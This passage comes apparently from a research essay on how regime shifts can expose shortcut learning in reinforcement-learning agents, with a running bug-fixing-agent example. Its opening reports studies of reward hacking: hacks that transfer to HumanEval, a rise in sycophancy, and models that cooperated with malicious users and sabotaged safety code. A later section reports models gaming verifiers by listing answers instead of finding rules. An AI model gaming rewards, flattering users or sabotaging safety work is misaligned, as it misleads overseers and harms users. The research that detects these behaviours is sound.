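| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, went from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning examples do not account for the whole effect. The hacks on HumanEval also differed in form from those in training, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than one trick. The exact rates are less certain, because the monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges.

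Other work found transfer between less similar tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to exploit coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Khalifa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude models by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings.

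Reward hacking does not always appear so easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the lab could not produce high rates of hacking in any reinforcement learning run it could afford to study.

### When local knowledge is legitimate

An agent can also fail in a new regime because it learned something true about the old one. Suppose an agent prescribes antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, and earns a reward when the drug works. (The example and its figures are invented.) At the training hospital, drug X works in 95% of cases and drug Y in 85%, so the agent learns to prescribe X. At a second hospital, where resistance to X is common, X works in 60% of cases and Y still works in 85%.

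This is the right choice at the training hospital, and a good doctor there would make it too. The same choice at the second hospital cures 25 fewer patients per hundred than Y would. Whether the agent has learned a shortcut depends on the criterion for a shortcut.

Checking whether a rule relies on a causal relation does not reliably identify shortcuts. The agent would pass this test because drug X kills susceptible bacteria, but its rule still fails at the second hospital, where fewer of the bacteria are susceptible. A good rule can also fail this test. A fever does not cause an infection, but it is a useful sign of one in any hospital, so an agent that uses it is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

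A better test is whether the designer would endorse the rule. A designer who built the agent for the training hospital would endorse it, but one who meant to sell the agent to both hospitals would not. Similarly, in the yellow-line maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek count choosing the gem as goal misgeneralization only if the designer intended the goal to be a line. But this test requires the designer to say where the agent is meant to work, which the reward does not specify.

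The third criterion, whether the agent revises the rule when told that the setting has changed, is the easiest to test. The experimenter gives the agent the second hospital's resistance figures and sees whether it switches to Y. If it does, it was treating the low resistance to X as a local fact. If it keeps prescribing X, it may have only a fixed habit. But an agent that reads only patient records cannot be given these figures, and a language agent may not treat them as true. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs by fine-tuning because models do not always treat information in a prompt as true. Even an agent that passes this test may fail to adapt to a change it has not been told about.

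Under each of these criteria, whether a policy counts as a shortcut depends on which environments are considered. Suppose the agent always prescribes X, while another policy looks up the local resistance figures and chooses the better drug. At the training hospital both policies prescribe X and cure 95% of patients, so testing them on more patients there can't distinguish them. Across both hospitals, with equal numbers of patients, always prescribing X cures 77.5% and looking up the figures cures 90%. Always prescribing X is therefore a shortcut relative to the two hospitals together, but not relative to the training hospital alone. If the set of environments also includes a hospital that keeps no resistance figures, the look-up policy may fail too.

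Even "the training hospital" is an incomplete description, because resistance there may change from year to year. A rule is a shortcut only relative to a stated class of regimes. Developers should state that class before they run the test, because otherwise they could exclude a hospital after the agent fails there.

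## What success or failure in a new regime proves

Suppose a developer has stated which codebases the bug-fixing agent should handle, and then tests it on a new one. The agent may fail because it learned a shortcut, or succeed because it reasons about bugs, but a single result supports either conclusion only to a degree, and sometimes hardly at all.

### Why a good training score is not enough

A very high score on fresh tasks from the training codebases can't replace a test on a new codebase, because of *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Nothing in the procedure favours the model the designer wanted, so arbitrary details such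 as the random seed can determine which one it produces.

One of their examples is epidemic forecasting. In the standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. In an invented example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 5. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15%.

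Large neural networks can perform almost equally well on ordinary test data and still differ in a new regime. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

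These systems learned from labelled data, but a similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. AIhub's *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021) explains that many accounts of how the environment works fit a limited set of training levels but differ on other levels.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where models that score alike in training can behave differently elsewhere, from cases where the cue carries information that the core features lack. In those cases, the best-scoring model has to use the cue, so every copy should show the same defect. This is a reason for developers to test several separately trained copies of an agent. If the copies score alike in training but differ widely in the new codebase, training did not determine how they behave there. If they all drop by the same amount, they may have all learned the same cue, or the new codebase may be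 harder.

### The argument and its premises

The usual argument from a new regime has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that reasons from core features succeeds wherever those features still determine success.
2. An agent that uses a shortcut fails where the cue is broken.
3. The new regime breaks the cue and keeps the core features.
4. So the agent's result in the new regime shows which kind of agent it is.

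An agent can understand its training regime perfectly and still lack the information it needs in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. In training, treatment A succeeds for 60% of them and treatment B for 40%. The AI then meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit everything the AI has observed. Under one, A now succeeds for 80% of patients and B for 20%. Under the other, A succeeds for 40% and B for 80%. Nothing in training favours either model, so the AI may choose the worse treatment without having relied on a shortcut.

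Defining general reasoning as reasoning that works across the stated class of regimes would keep the premise true, because this AI would not qualify. But it would also weaken the conclusion, because a failure would then show only that the agent does not reason generally, which can be true of an agent that takes no shortcut. It seems better to claim only that reasoning agents succeed more often in the new regime than agents that rely on the cue.

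Success in a new regime doesn't prove that an agent has avoided learning a shortcut, because some shortcuts transfer. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in colour. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. A new maze decorated with the same paints would have been a new regime, but the rats would presumably still have passed.

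*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found something similar in question answering, again with models that were not trained by reinforcement learning. The study trained new models on each of the datasets that earlier work had used as held-out tests for models trained on SQuAD, a collection of reading questions. It then measured how much the new models relied on seven shortcuts found in SQuAD. With two exceptions, they relied on these shortcuts about as much as a SQuAD-trained model did, or more, and even the two exceptions relied significantly on three or four of them. If a shortcut works in both the training data and the held-out data, the held-out test won't reveal it, and the shortcut may even raise the score.

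Shortcuts that transfer to a new regime do not refute the premise, because it covers only regimes where the cue is broken. But success in a new regime is evidence against a shortcut only if there is some reason to think the cue broke there.

Many benchmarks seem poorly suited to detecting shortcuts. If a shift breaks the cues that models rely on, the models that gain most from those cues in training should suffer most from the shift. On many popular benchmarks, however, models with higher accuracy on the original data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on a spurious feature, and shows that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets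 it examines still show the pattern, which suggests that they do not break the relevant cues. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2025) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that models that do better on the original data do worse on the shifted data.

The cue may also break in only part of the new regime. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent subsets of shifted datasets in which the usual positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy broke down, although it held for the datasets as a whole. If 90% of the bug reports in a new codebase still name the right file, an agent that fixes 60% of those bugs and none of the others will score 54%, which looks like a small, ordinary drop from 60%.

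Developers cannot confirm that a regime breaks every cue, because some cues will not have occurred to anyone. But a developer who suspects a particular cue can check whether the regime breaks it, for instance by counting how many of the new reports name the faulty file. The agent's result in that regime is then evidence about that cue but not about others. The developer also needs to check separately whether the core features still determine success.

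Even if all three premises hold approximately, the conclusion is too strong. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to warn against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain its performance. Failures should be interpreted with similar caution, because an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. It is more sensible to ask how much a result should change the developer's beliefs than to treat it as proof.

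### Evidence by degree

Take the codebase where customers write the bug reports, and suppose that before the test the developer thinks it 50% likely that the agent relies on file names. Failure means scoring below a threshold that the developer set in advance. If the agent relies on file names, it fails with probability 0.8 (some customers may happen to mention the right file). If it does not, it still fails with probability 0.3, perhaps because the code is harder. All these figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shortcut after a failure is

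P(shortcut | failure) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

The table repeats the calculation for other tests, always starting from 50%.

| Test | Chance of failure with a shortcut | Chance of failure without one | Probability of a shortcut after a failure | Probability of a shortcut after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% | 22% |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.80 | 0.05 | 94% | 17% |
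| Fewer missed shortcuts | 0.98 | 0.30 | 77% | 3% |
| New codebase mostly keeps the cue | 0.35 | 0.30 | 54% | 48% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.3 to 0.05 makes a failure much stronger evidence of a shortcut but has little effect on how strongly a pass counts against one. To make a pass convincing, the developer has to make it hard for an agent with a shortcut to succeed. The last row shows a transferable shortcut, for which neither result changes the estimate by more than four points. Such a test can still measure how well the agent will do in similar codebases, but it is nearly useless for finding out why the agent succeeds or fails.

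The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the developer had thought a shortcut only 10% likely, a failure in the original test would raise the figure to 23%, and other explanations would remain more likely. Starting again from 50%, failures in the original test and in a second codebase would raise it to 88%, provided that the failures are independent given whether the agent has the shortcut. Often they won't be. For example, if both codebases use a build tool that the agent cannot operate, the second failure adds almost no evidence of a shortcut.

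### How much success would prove causal knowledge

An agent that keeps succeeding as more and more conditions change becomes harder to explain by a shortcut. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about where this leads. They describe the environment as a network of variables in which the probabilities of each variable depend on its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility U, a number that plays the role of reward. Its *regret* is the shortfall from the best possible policy π*,

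δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U].

The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable without regard to the others (for instance, by fixing or flipping its value), and random mixtures, which apply different interventions with set probabilities.

If an agent has zero regret under all such mixtures, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal network upstream of the utility, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. This holds for almost all decision tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

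The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. In the invented hospital from earlier, drug X cures 95% of patients and drug Y cures 85%. Suppose an experimenter makes a random share q of the infections completely resistant to X. X now cures 95 × (1 − q)% of patients, and an agent that always makes the best choice will switch to Y once q passes 10.5%. An observer can work out the ratio between the two original cure rates from that switching point alone, and can reconstruct the whole network from enough such points.

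In this theorem, "learning a causal model" means that the agent's policies carry the same information as the model. It does not establish that the agent consults anything like a diagram of causes when it decides. The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment. This excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions alter the states that follow.
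- At least one shift changes which policy is best, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This costs little generality, because adapting to an unannounced shift is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the restriction on actions that change the environment and shows how to apply the result to tasks with many steps. This makes the result relevant to agents like the bug-fixer. The main difficulty is that it still requires low regret under every mixture.

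A handful of regimes falls far short of this requirement. Even ten yes-or-no variables allow thirty single-variable interventions (fixing each variable at yes, fixing it at no, or flipping it) and infinitely many mixtures of them. A new codebase is only one such shift, and it usually changes many variables at once in ways that nobody has listed. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, though less complete. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives similar theorems from low average regret, a weaker requirement, but they too imply only the internal distinctions that the test tasks require.

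Competence at long tasks is also informative, though about something narrower. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve many different sequences of goals in one environment. They prove that the policy of such an agent determines the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

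where n is the greatest number of successive goals the agent can handle and δ is now its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model. But the original theorem assumes an environment whose workings do not change. An agent could have an excellent model of the training codebases and still go wrong in the next one, as the medical AI did with its new patients.

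### From one regime to an unknown one

Developers usually test an agent on a held-out codebase to predict how it will do on future customers' code, which they have not seen. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) describes a similar problem in research on training methods. Vinitsky argues that researchers who propose a new reinforcement learning algorithm implicitly claim that its gains will carry over to a "hidden challenge problem" that nobody has specified, and that results on standard benchmarks are very weak evidence for this claim. Vinitsky suggests testing on a very large number of benchmarks, but admits that these would still be proxies for the problem people care about.

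If the test regimes were a random sample of those the agent will meet, we could use the test results to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. Five passes out of five would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with failure in as many as 45% of all regimes. It would take 59 passes without a failure to bring that figure below 5%.

Test regimes are rarely a random sample, though. A developer may pick a codebase because its reports omit file names. This helps to explain the agent's behaviour by detecting one shortcut, but the codebase may be unlike what most customers have. Or the developer may pick whatever is easy to obtain, which may help to forecast the agent's average score but probably resembles the training data and shares its cues. One codebase probably can't serve both purposes well.

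Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular decisions in a new regime, assuming the agent acts on an accurate model of the training regime. This generally works better when the new conditions were already common in training, so predictions are likely to be weakest for unfamiliar regimes, where developers most need them.

### Whether reasoning and shortcuts are alternatives

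Agents can rely on a cue to different degrees, although the discussion so far has treated a shortcut as either present or absent. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, then measured how closely each copy's associations between gender and profession followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies that differed only in their random seeds, while their task scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. Any cutoff for deciding which copies had a gender shortcut would be arbitrary. The bias towards easily extracted features that Hermann and colleagues measured also varied in degree.

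An agent can also combine the two approaches. A bug-fixing agent might open the named file whenever a report names one and trace the failure when it doesn't. It would do well on the customers' reports, which name no files, and badly in a codebase whose reports name the wrong ones. Calling it simply a reasoner or a shortcut-taker would hide the most useful fact about it, which is when it uses each approach.

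Suppose an agent follows the file name in a fraction w of cases and otherwise traces the fault, which succeeds 60% of the time. If every report names the wrong file, the agent's success rate is 0.6 × (1 − w). That is 60% if it never follows the name, 30% if it does so half the time, and zero if it always does. The developer can then estimate w instead of just deciding whether the agent has a shortcut. Bayes' rule still applies, with hypotheses such as "the agent follows the file name in more than half of cases".

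## How to design a regime shift that exposes a shortcut

An estimate of how often an agent follows misleading file names is only as good as the codebase it comes from. If that codebase also has stranger code or a slower test suite, some of the agent's failures may have nothing to do with file names. A shift to a new regime can isolate a shortcut only if it meets three conditions:

1. The suspected cue no longer predicts reward.
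2. The intended reasoning can still solve the task.
3. Everything else stays the same, or the developer measures how it changes.

The first condition reduces missed shortcuts, and the other two reduce false alarms.

These conditions are easy to violate by accident. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers could edit them. They warn that some edits change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes the comparison with the original game ambiguous. Existing designs range from renaming a few objects to moving the agent into a different real setting, and the more realistic designs are generally less controlled.

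### Renaming that preserves structure

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*, a method that changes only names, and applies it to logic puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains, their cars and whether each train goes east or west, and must find a general rule. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But the model can also just list that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that checks only the direction of each train will accept both answers.

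The test therefore verifies the same answer twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a copy in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other attributes. Let V(H, T) be 1 if the verifier accepts answer H on puzzle T, and let Φ(T) be the renamed puzzle. The answer is a shortcut if

V(H, T) = 1 and V(H, Φ(T)) = 0.

If train0 is renamed t1, the red-car rule still sends it east, but the list fails because it doesn't include t1. The method meets all three conditions by construction: the old names become useless, any rule about the trains' attributes works as well as before, and nothing else changes. The model doesn't make a second attempt, so neither a harder puzzle nor bad luck can explain the result.

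Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The table shows results for several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at three settings for how long it reasons.

| Model | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250: solved with a general rule | Hardest 250: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 18 |
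| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 84 | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 1 |

(The published total is 84, but the counts by tier add up to 83.) More reasoning produced both more real solutions and more shortcuts. On the hardest puzzles, a verifier that accepted lists would have given GPT-5 mini at high effort a score of about 68% instead of 44%.

Eight models that had not trained on verifier rewards, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. The comparison is only suggestive, partly because OpenAI does not publish its training methods in full, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of its models had trained this way. Two open models that did train on verifier rewards, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also produced no shortcuts, though OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, produced 13.

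A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, the first with the verifier that accepts lists and the second with the renaming verifier. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training. The first copy's two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated, and by step 500 they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's two scores stayed nearly equal. Since the runs differed only in the verifier, the one that accepts lists must have caused the shortcut.

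The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, a fairly small model in the training run, and commercial models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. The method is also limited because renaming exposes only a dependence on names. If every eastbound train in a puzzle happens to have both a red car and a short car, a rule about colour will pass both checks even if the true rule concerns length. To test an agent that acts rather than just giving an answer, developers would have to rename parts of the environment, such as the files and functions of a codebase, and run the agent again.

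### Making the task easier

An agent may fail in a new regime only because the task is harder. Developers can rule this out by making the new task easier than the old one, as HackAtari does for Atari games. The idea came from a discovery about Pong, a game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball.

The computer-controlled opponent in Pong follows the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that an agent could use the opponent's paddle in place of the ball. They had converted one of their agents into a readable decision tree, which compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Ordinary agents that had mastered the game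 did no better than random play.

A more common method of looking inside those agents, mapping the screen regions that influenced their choices, had not revealed the problem. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) shows how such a map can mislead an observer into thinking the agent understands the game. When the opponent is hidden, the same agent moves its paddle down and misses the ball.

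Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might confuse an agent for other reasons. HackAtari includes a subtler version, "lazy enemy", in which the opponent remains visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used this version to test agents trained only on the ordinary game. Scores range from −21 to 21.

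| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with a separate image layer for each type of object | 19 | 17 |
| People with 10–15 minutes' practice | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

People did slightly better against the lazy enemy, so the game had not become harder for them. One of the PPO agents kept nearly all of its score without any training on the new version, so training on ordinary Pong can be enough to play the new version well. These results and the earlier finding about the paddles are strong evidence that the DQN and PPO agents had learned the shortcut. IMPALA, which uses a different network, apparently depended on it much less.

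The pattern extended beyond Pong. In a comparison on 15 games, with one edited version of each, IMPALA lost more than half its score on ten, and the other standard agents did worse. The 128 human participants improved on 13 of the 15. They did worse on a new maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* and, slightly, on a version of *Bank Heist* in which police cars constantly chase the player. Those two edits may therefore not be simplifications, which nobody could have known without the human scores. *JAXtari* reports a similar result for PPO agents on its own 15 games, with losses on most of the edited versions, including simpler ones.

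Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That seems too strong for games where nobody has identified the shortcut. In *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a road full of cars. When all the cars stopped, people doubled their score from 18 to 36, while PPO fell from 31 to 8 and IMPALA rose from 33 to 35. In another version, the cars stopped at the edge, and PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. A single shortcut that only PPO had learned is unlikely to explain this reversal. Making the task easier rules out difficulty as the cause of a failure, but the agents may still have behaved erratically because the screens were unlike any they had seen.

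The *Kangaroo* test has a different problem, because the edit removed the main behavior that training had rewarded. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. With the monkeys gone, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. This shows that the agent had not learned to rescue the joey, but its failure is better described as the result of a badly chosen reward than as reliance on a cue.

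### Changing one visual factor at a time

If several things change at once, you can't tell which of them caused a drop in score. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple platform game whose background, lighting and character appearance can be changed separately while the rules and rewards stay fixed. In each of the benchmark's 34 pairs, the training and test conditions differ in a single visual setting.

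A short derivation explains why this allows a drop to be traced to its cause. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image the agent sees, and ξ the visual settings. The settings determine O_ξ(o|s), the probability that state s produces image o. The agent's policy π(a|o) depends only on the image, but averaging over images gives the policy that it in effect follows in the game itself:

π_ξ(a|s) = Σ_o π(a|o) × O_ξ(o|s).

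The rules and rewards depend only on the state s and action a, so any difference in score between two visual settings must come from a difference between the two versions of the policy π_ξ. If only the background has changed, the background caused the difference.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents with ten random seeds for each pair. Colour and image filters cut the average success rate from 83% to 11%, and lighting effects cut it from 82% to 16%. A new background reduced it from 90% to 42%, and a new appearance for the agent's own character from 76% to 60%. The filters reduced the distance the agents travelled by only about 12%, so they kept moving but seldom finished the course. (A fixed policy of running right and jumping finished 59% of the time, though with far lower reward, which is a useful reminder to find out what a trivial policy can score.)

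These experiments keep the task solvable and hold everything else fixed, but most of them do not break a link between a cue and reward. An agent trained only on black backgrounds cannot have learned that black predicts reward, because the background was black whether it succeeded or failed. If it fails against a purple background, it is sensitive to an irrelevant feature, which is a serious weakness but not a shortcut in the sense used here. To test for a shortcut in the same game, a developer could train agents on levels where the background colour indicates when to jump, and then change the colours.

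Agents trained only on black backgrounds lost 98.9% of their success rate when the background was purple, lime or indigo, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8% on the same three colours. A developer who sees a drop as large as the first should therefore check how much the shifted factor varied in training before concluding anything about how the agent reasons.

### Hidden structure that the designer sets

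In some shortcuts, the agent remembers a fact about the training regime when it should work the fact out anew. A designer can test for these by building tasks around a hidden fact and then changing it. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani et al., 2026) does this with text games for language agents. In one game, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 in each of ten rounds, and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The agent isn't told that every target comes from a small set, such as 137 and 793. A good agent begins with binary search, notices that the numbers recur, and starts guessing them first.

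An agent trained on a hidden set containing 137 and 793 could memorise those numbers instead of learning to look for repetition. Both approaches would score well on more rounds of the same kind, but only an agent that looks for repetition would do well with a new set. The range of numbers controls how difficult a round is, and the size of the hidden set controls how difficult the pattern is to find, so the designer can keep either difficulty constant when the hidden numbers change.

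Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding it for its total score over a sequence of ten related tasks. They compared it with the starting model and with a copy trained on single tasks. When the hidden facts were new, the model trained on sequences had the highest total in five of six games. In number guessing, it scored 6.1, against 4.0 for the single-task copy and 2.8 for the starting model. In *Secretary*, a game about when to accept a candidate, all three scored about the same. These results are good evidence that the model had learned more than the particular facts in its training.

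In a harder test, the researchers trained on three games and tested on a fourth. The trained model beat the starting model on all four games, by 14% on average. This result is more ambiguous because the comparison did not include the single-task copy, so training may have taught the model to look for patterns or only to play text games better.

Improvement over the ten rounds can be a misleading measure of whether a model learned the hidden fact, because a model that starts well has little room to improve, and one that starts badly can improve a lot and still do poorly. In *Hangman*, for example, the starting model improved by 33% over the sequence and the trained one by only 5%, yet the trained model had the higher score in the last round.

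Mittal and colleagues therefore also swapped models partway through a sequence. One model played the early rounds of number guessing, and another received the record of those rounds and played the rest. Replacing the single-task model with the sequence-trained one raised the remaining score by 13–30% in the later rounds and by 1–17% in the early rounds. In this game, training had improved the use of evidence more than the gathering of it. A developer could use the same method to tell whether a failing agent never found the relevant facts or found them and ignored them.

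### Natural regimes

The designs above all require someone to think of what to change. Testing on a real codebase, hospital or market period can also break cues that nobody suspected, and it gives a more realistic idea of how the agent will perform in use. However, many things change at once in such a test. Cherepanov and colleagues raise this objection even against artificial benchmarks such as Procgen, whose new levels differ from the old ones in both appearance and layout.

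Developers can recover some control by measuring the differences. In the codebase with the customers' reports, they might record repair size, report length and test duration, then compare bugs that are similar in these respects. They could also compare the few reports that name the right file with the rest. But the bugs that customers can locate are probably easier, so part of the difference would remain unexplained. Editing a natural regime, for instance by masking company names and dates in market data, makes it less realistic but gives a clearer result.

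### Controls

If an agent passes a test for shortcuts, the developer still needs to know that the test could have caught one. The most direct way to find out is to plant a shortcut on purpose. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, did this with small data-modelling tasks for language agents. In one task, each row of data comes from a source such as a particular device, and the value to predict is

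y = β·x + b + noise,

where x is the row's measurements, β is a set of weights that the agent can learn, and b is a random offset specific to the device. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each offset instead of predicting it. The hidden test uses new devices, for which looking up is impossible but the β·x part still works.

On tasks scored by accuracy, solutions that used a planted shortcut did worse on the hidden test than on the public one by a median of 25 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the others. The language models that judged which solutions used the shortcut could see the hidden scores, so their judgments were not fully independent of the hidden test. The experiment also measured what seven finished agents did when a shortcut was available, not what reinforcement learning had taught them. To test for shortcuts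 learned in training, a developer would plant a cue in the training tasks, as Yang and colleagues did with their web-index tag, and check that the test detects the resulting habit.

The agent should be about as likely to use the planted shortcut as the suspected one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) put deliberate exploits in text games and found that most models used them more often as the games became harder. A shortcut planted in easy tasks may therefore go unused, and one planted in very hard tasks may be much easier to detect than the suspected one.

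A second control is an agent trained in the target regime, which shows whether success there is possible and how much to expect. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues trained Pong agents that never received the opponent's position. These agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent, so the ordinary agents had not failed at the second version for lack of information. However, an agent trained in the target regime may find a new shortcut there, so its success doesn't prove that the intended reasoning can attain the reward.

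Developers should also choose the test regimes before training begins. Otherwise they may unintentionally keep the regimes that give the result they expect. For the human comparison in HackAtari, Delfosse and colleagues chose edited games on which most agents were already known to do badly. For KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues chose their 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same type of agent. Their results show that severe failures exist and help to explain them, but because of this selection, the average drop is weak evidence of how often an agent would fail under a change picked in advance.

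### A test for the bug-fixing agent

For the bug-fixing agent, the suspected cue is the file name in the report. Before training, the company sets aside several codebases and picks 300 bugs from them. It writes three reports for each bug, similar in length and in how they describe the symptoms. One names the right file, one names no file, and one names a plausible but wrong file. The code, tests and time limit are the same for all three.

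The report that names the wrong file is the most informative, because it also exposes an agent that traces bugs only when the report names no file. The agent should not be penalized for opening the wrong file first, since a sensible developer would probably do the same. It should be judged on whether it notices that the bug is not there and keeps looking, so the time limit has to allow for the detour. A few experienced developers should also try a sample of the bugs using the misleading reports, to confirm that they can still find them.

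The company then trains two more copies of the starting model as controls. One trains by reinforcement learning on other bugs from the same new codebases, with all three kinds of report. The other learns by imitation from recorded runs that go straight to the named file and edit it, so it has the shortcut by design. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Report | Agent under test | Copy trained in the target regime | Copy with the planted shortcut |
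|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right file | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| Names no file | 35% | 50% | 8% |
| Names a wrong file | 15% | 48% | 2% |

The test works, since it clearly detects the planted shortcut. The copy trained in the target regime has learned to do without the name and still loses 8 points when the name is removed, so the missing information accounts for a drop of roughly that size. The agent under test loses 25 points, which leaves 17 that the missing information doesn't explain.

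If the agent could trace faults as well as the copy trained in the target regime, its score on the misleading reports would imply that it follows the name in a share w of cases, where

0.48 × (1 − w) = 0.15,

so w is about 0.69. But the agent has had less practice at tracing and may be worse at it, in which case the true share is lower. The record of its edits can help to settle the matter. An agent that relies on the name will keep editing the wrong file that the report names, whereas one that cannot trace will make its failed edits in all sorts of places.

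These 300 bugs test for only one cue, so the company should also reserve a codebase with real customers' reports, leave those reports unedited, and run the agent on it once, after all training and tuning have finished. If the agent does well on the rewritten reports but badly on this codebase, the developers will have to look for a cue they had not thought of, or for some other difference between the codebases.

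## How to measure transfer

The test with rewritten bug reports checks for one shortcut. Developers usually also want to know how much of an agent's improvement carries over to a new codebase. Several measures quantify this, and they can give completely different results for the same agent.

Suppose training raises the bug-fixing agent's score from 20% to 60% on new tasks from its training codebases, and from 18% to 26% in a held-out codebase. A second copy of the starting model, trained in the held-out codebase instead, scores 30% on bugs there that it did not train on. These figures are invented and separate from those in the last example. Let I₀ and I₁ be the agent's scores in the training regime before and after training, O₀ and O₁ its scores in the held-out regime, and O* the score of the copy trained there.

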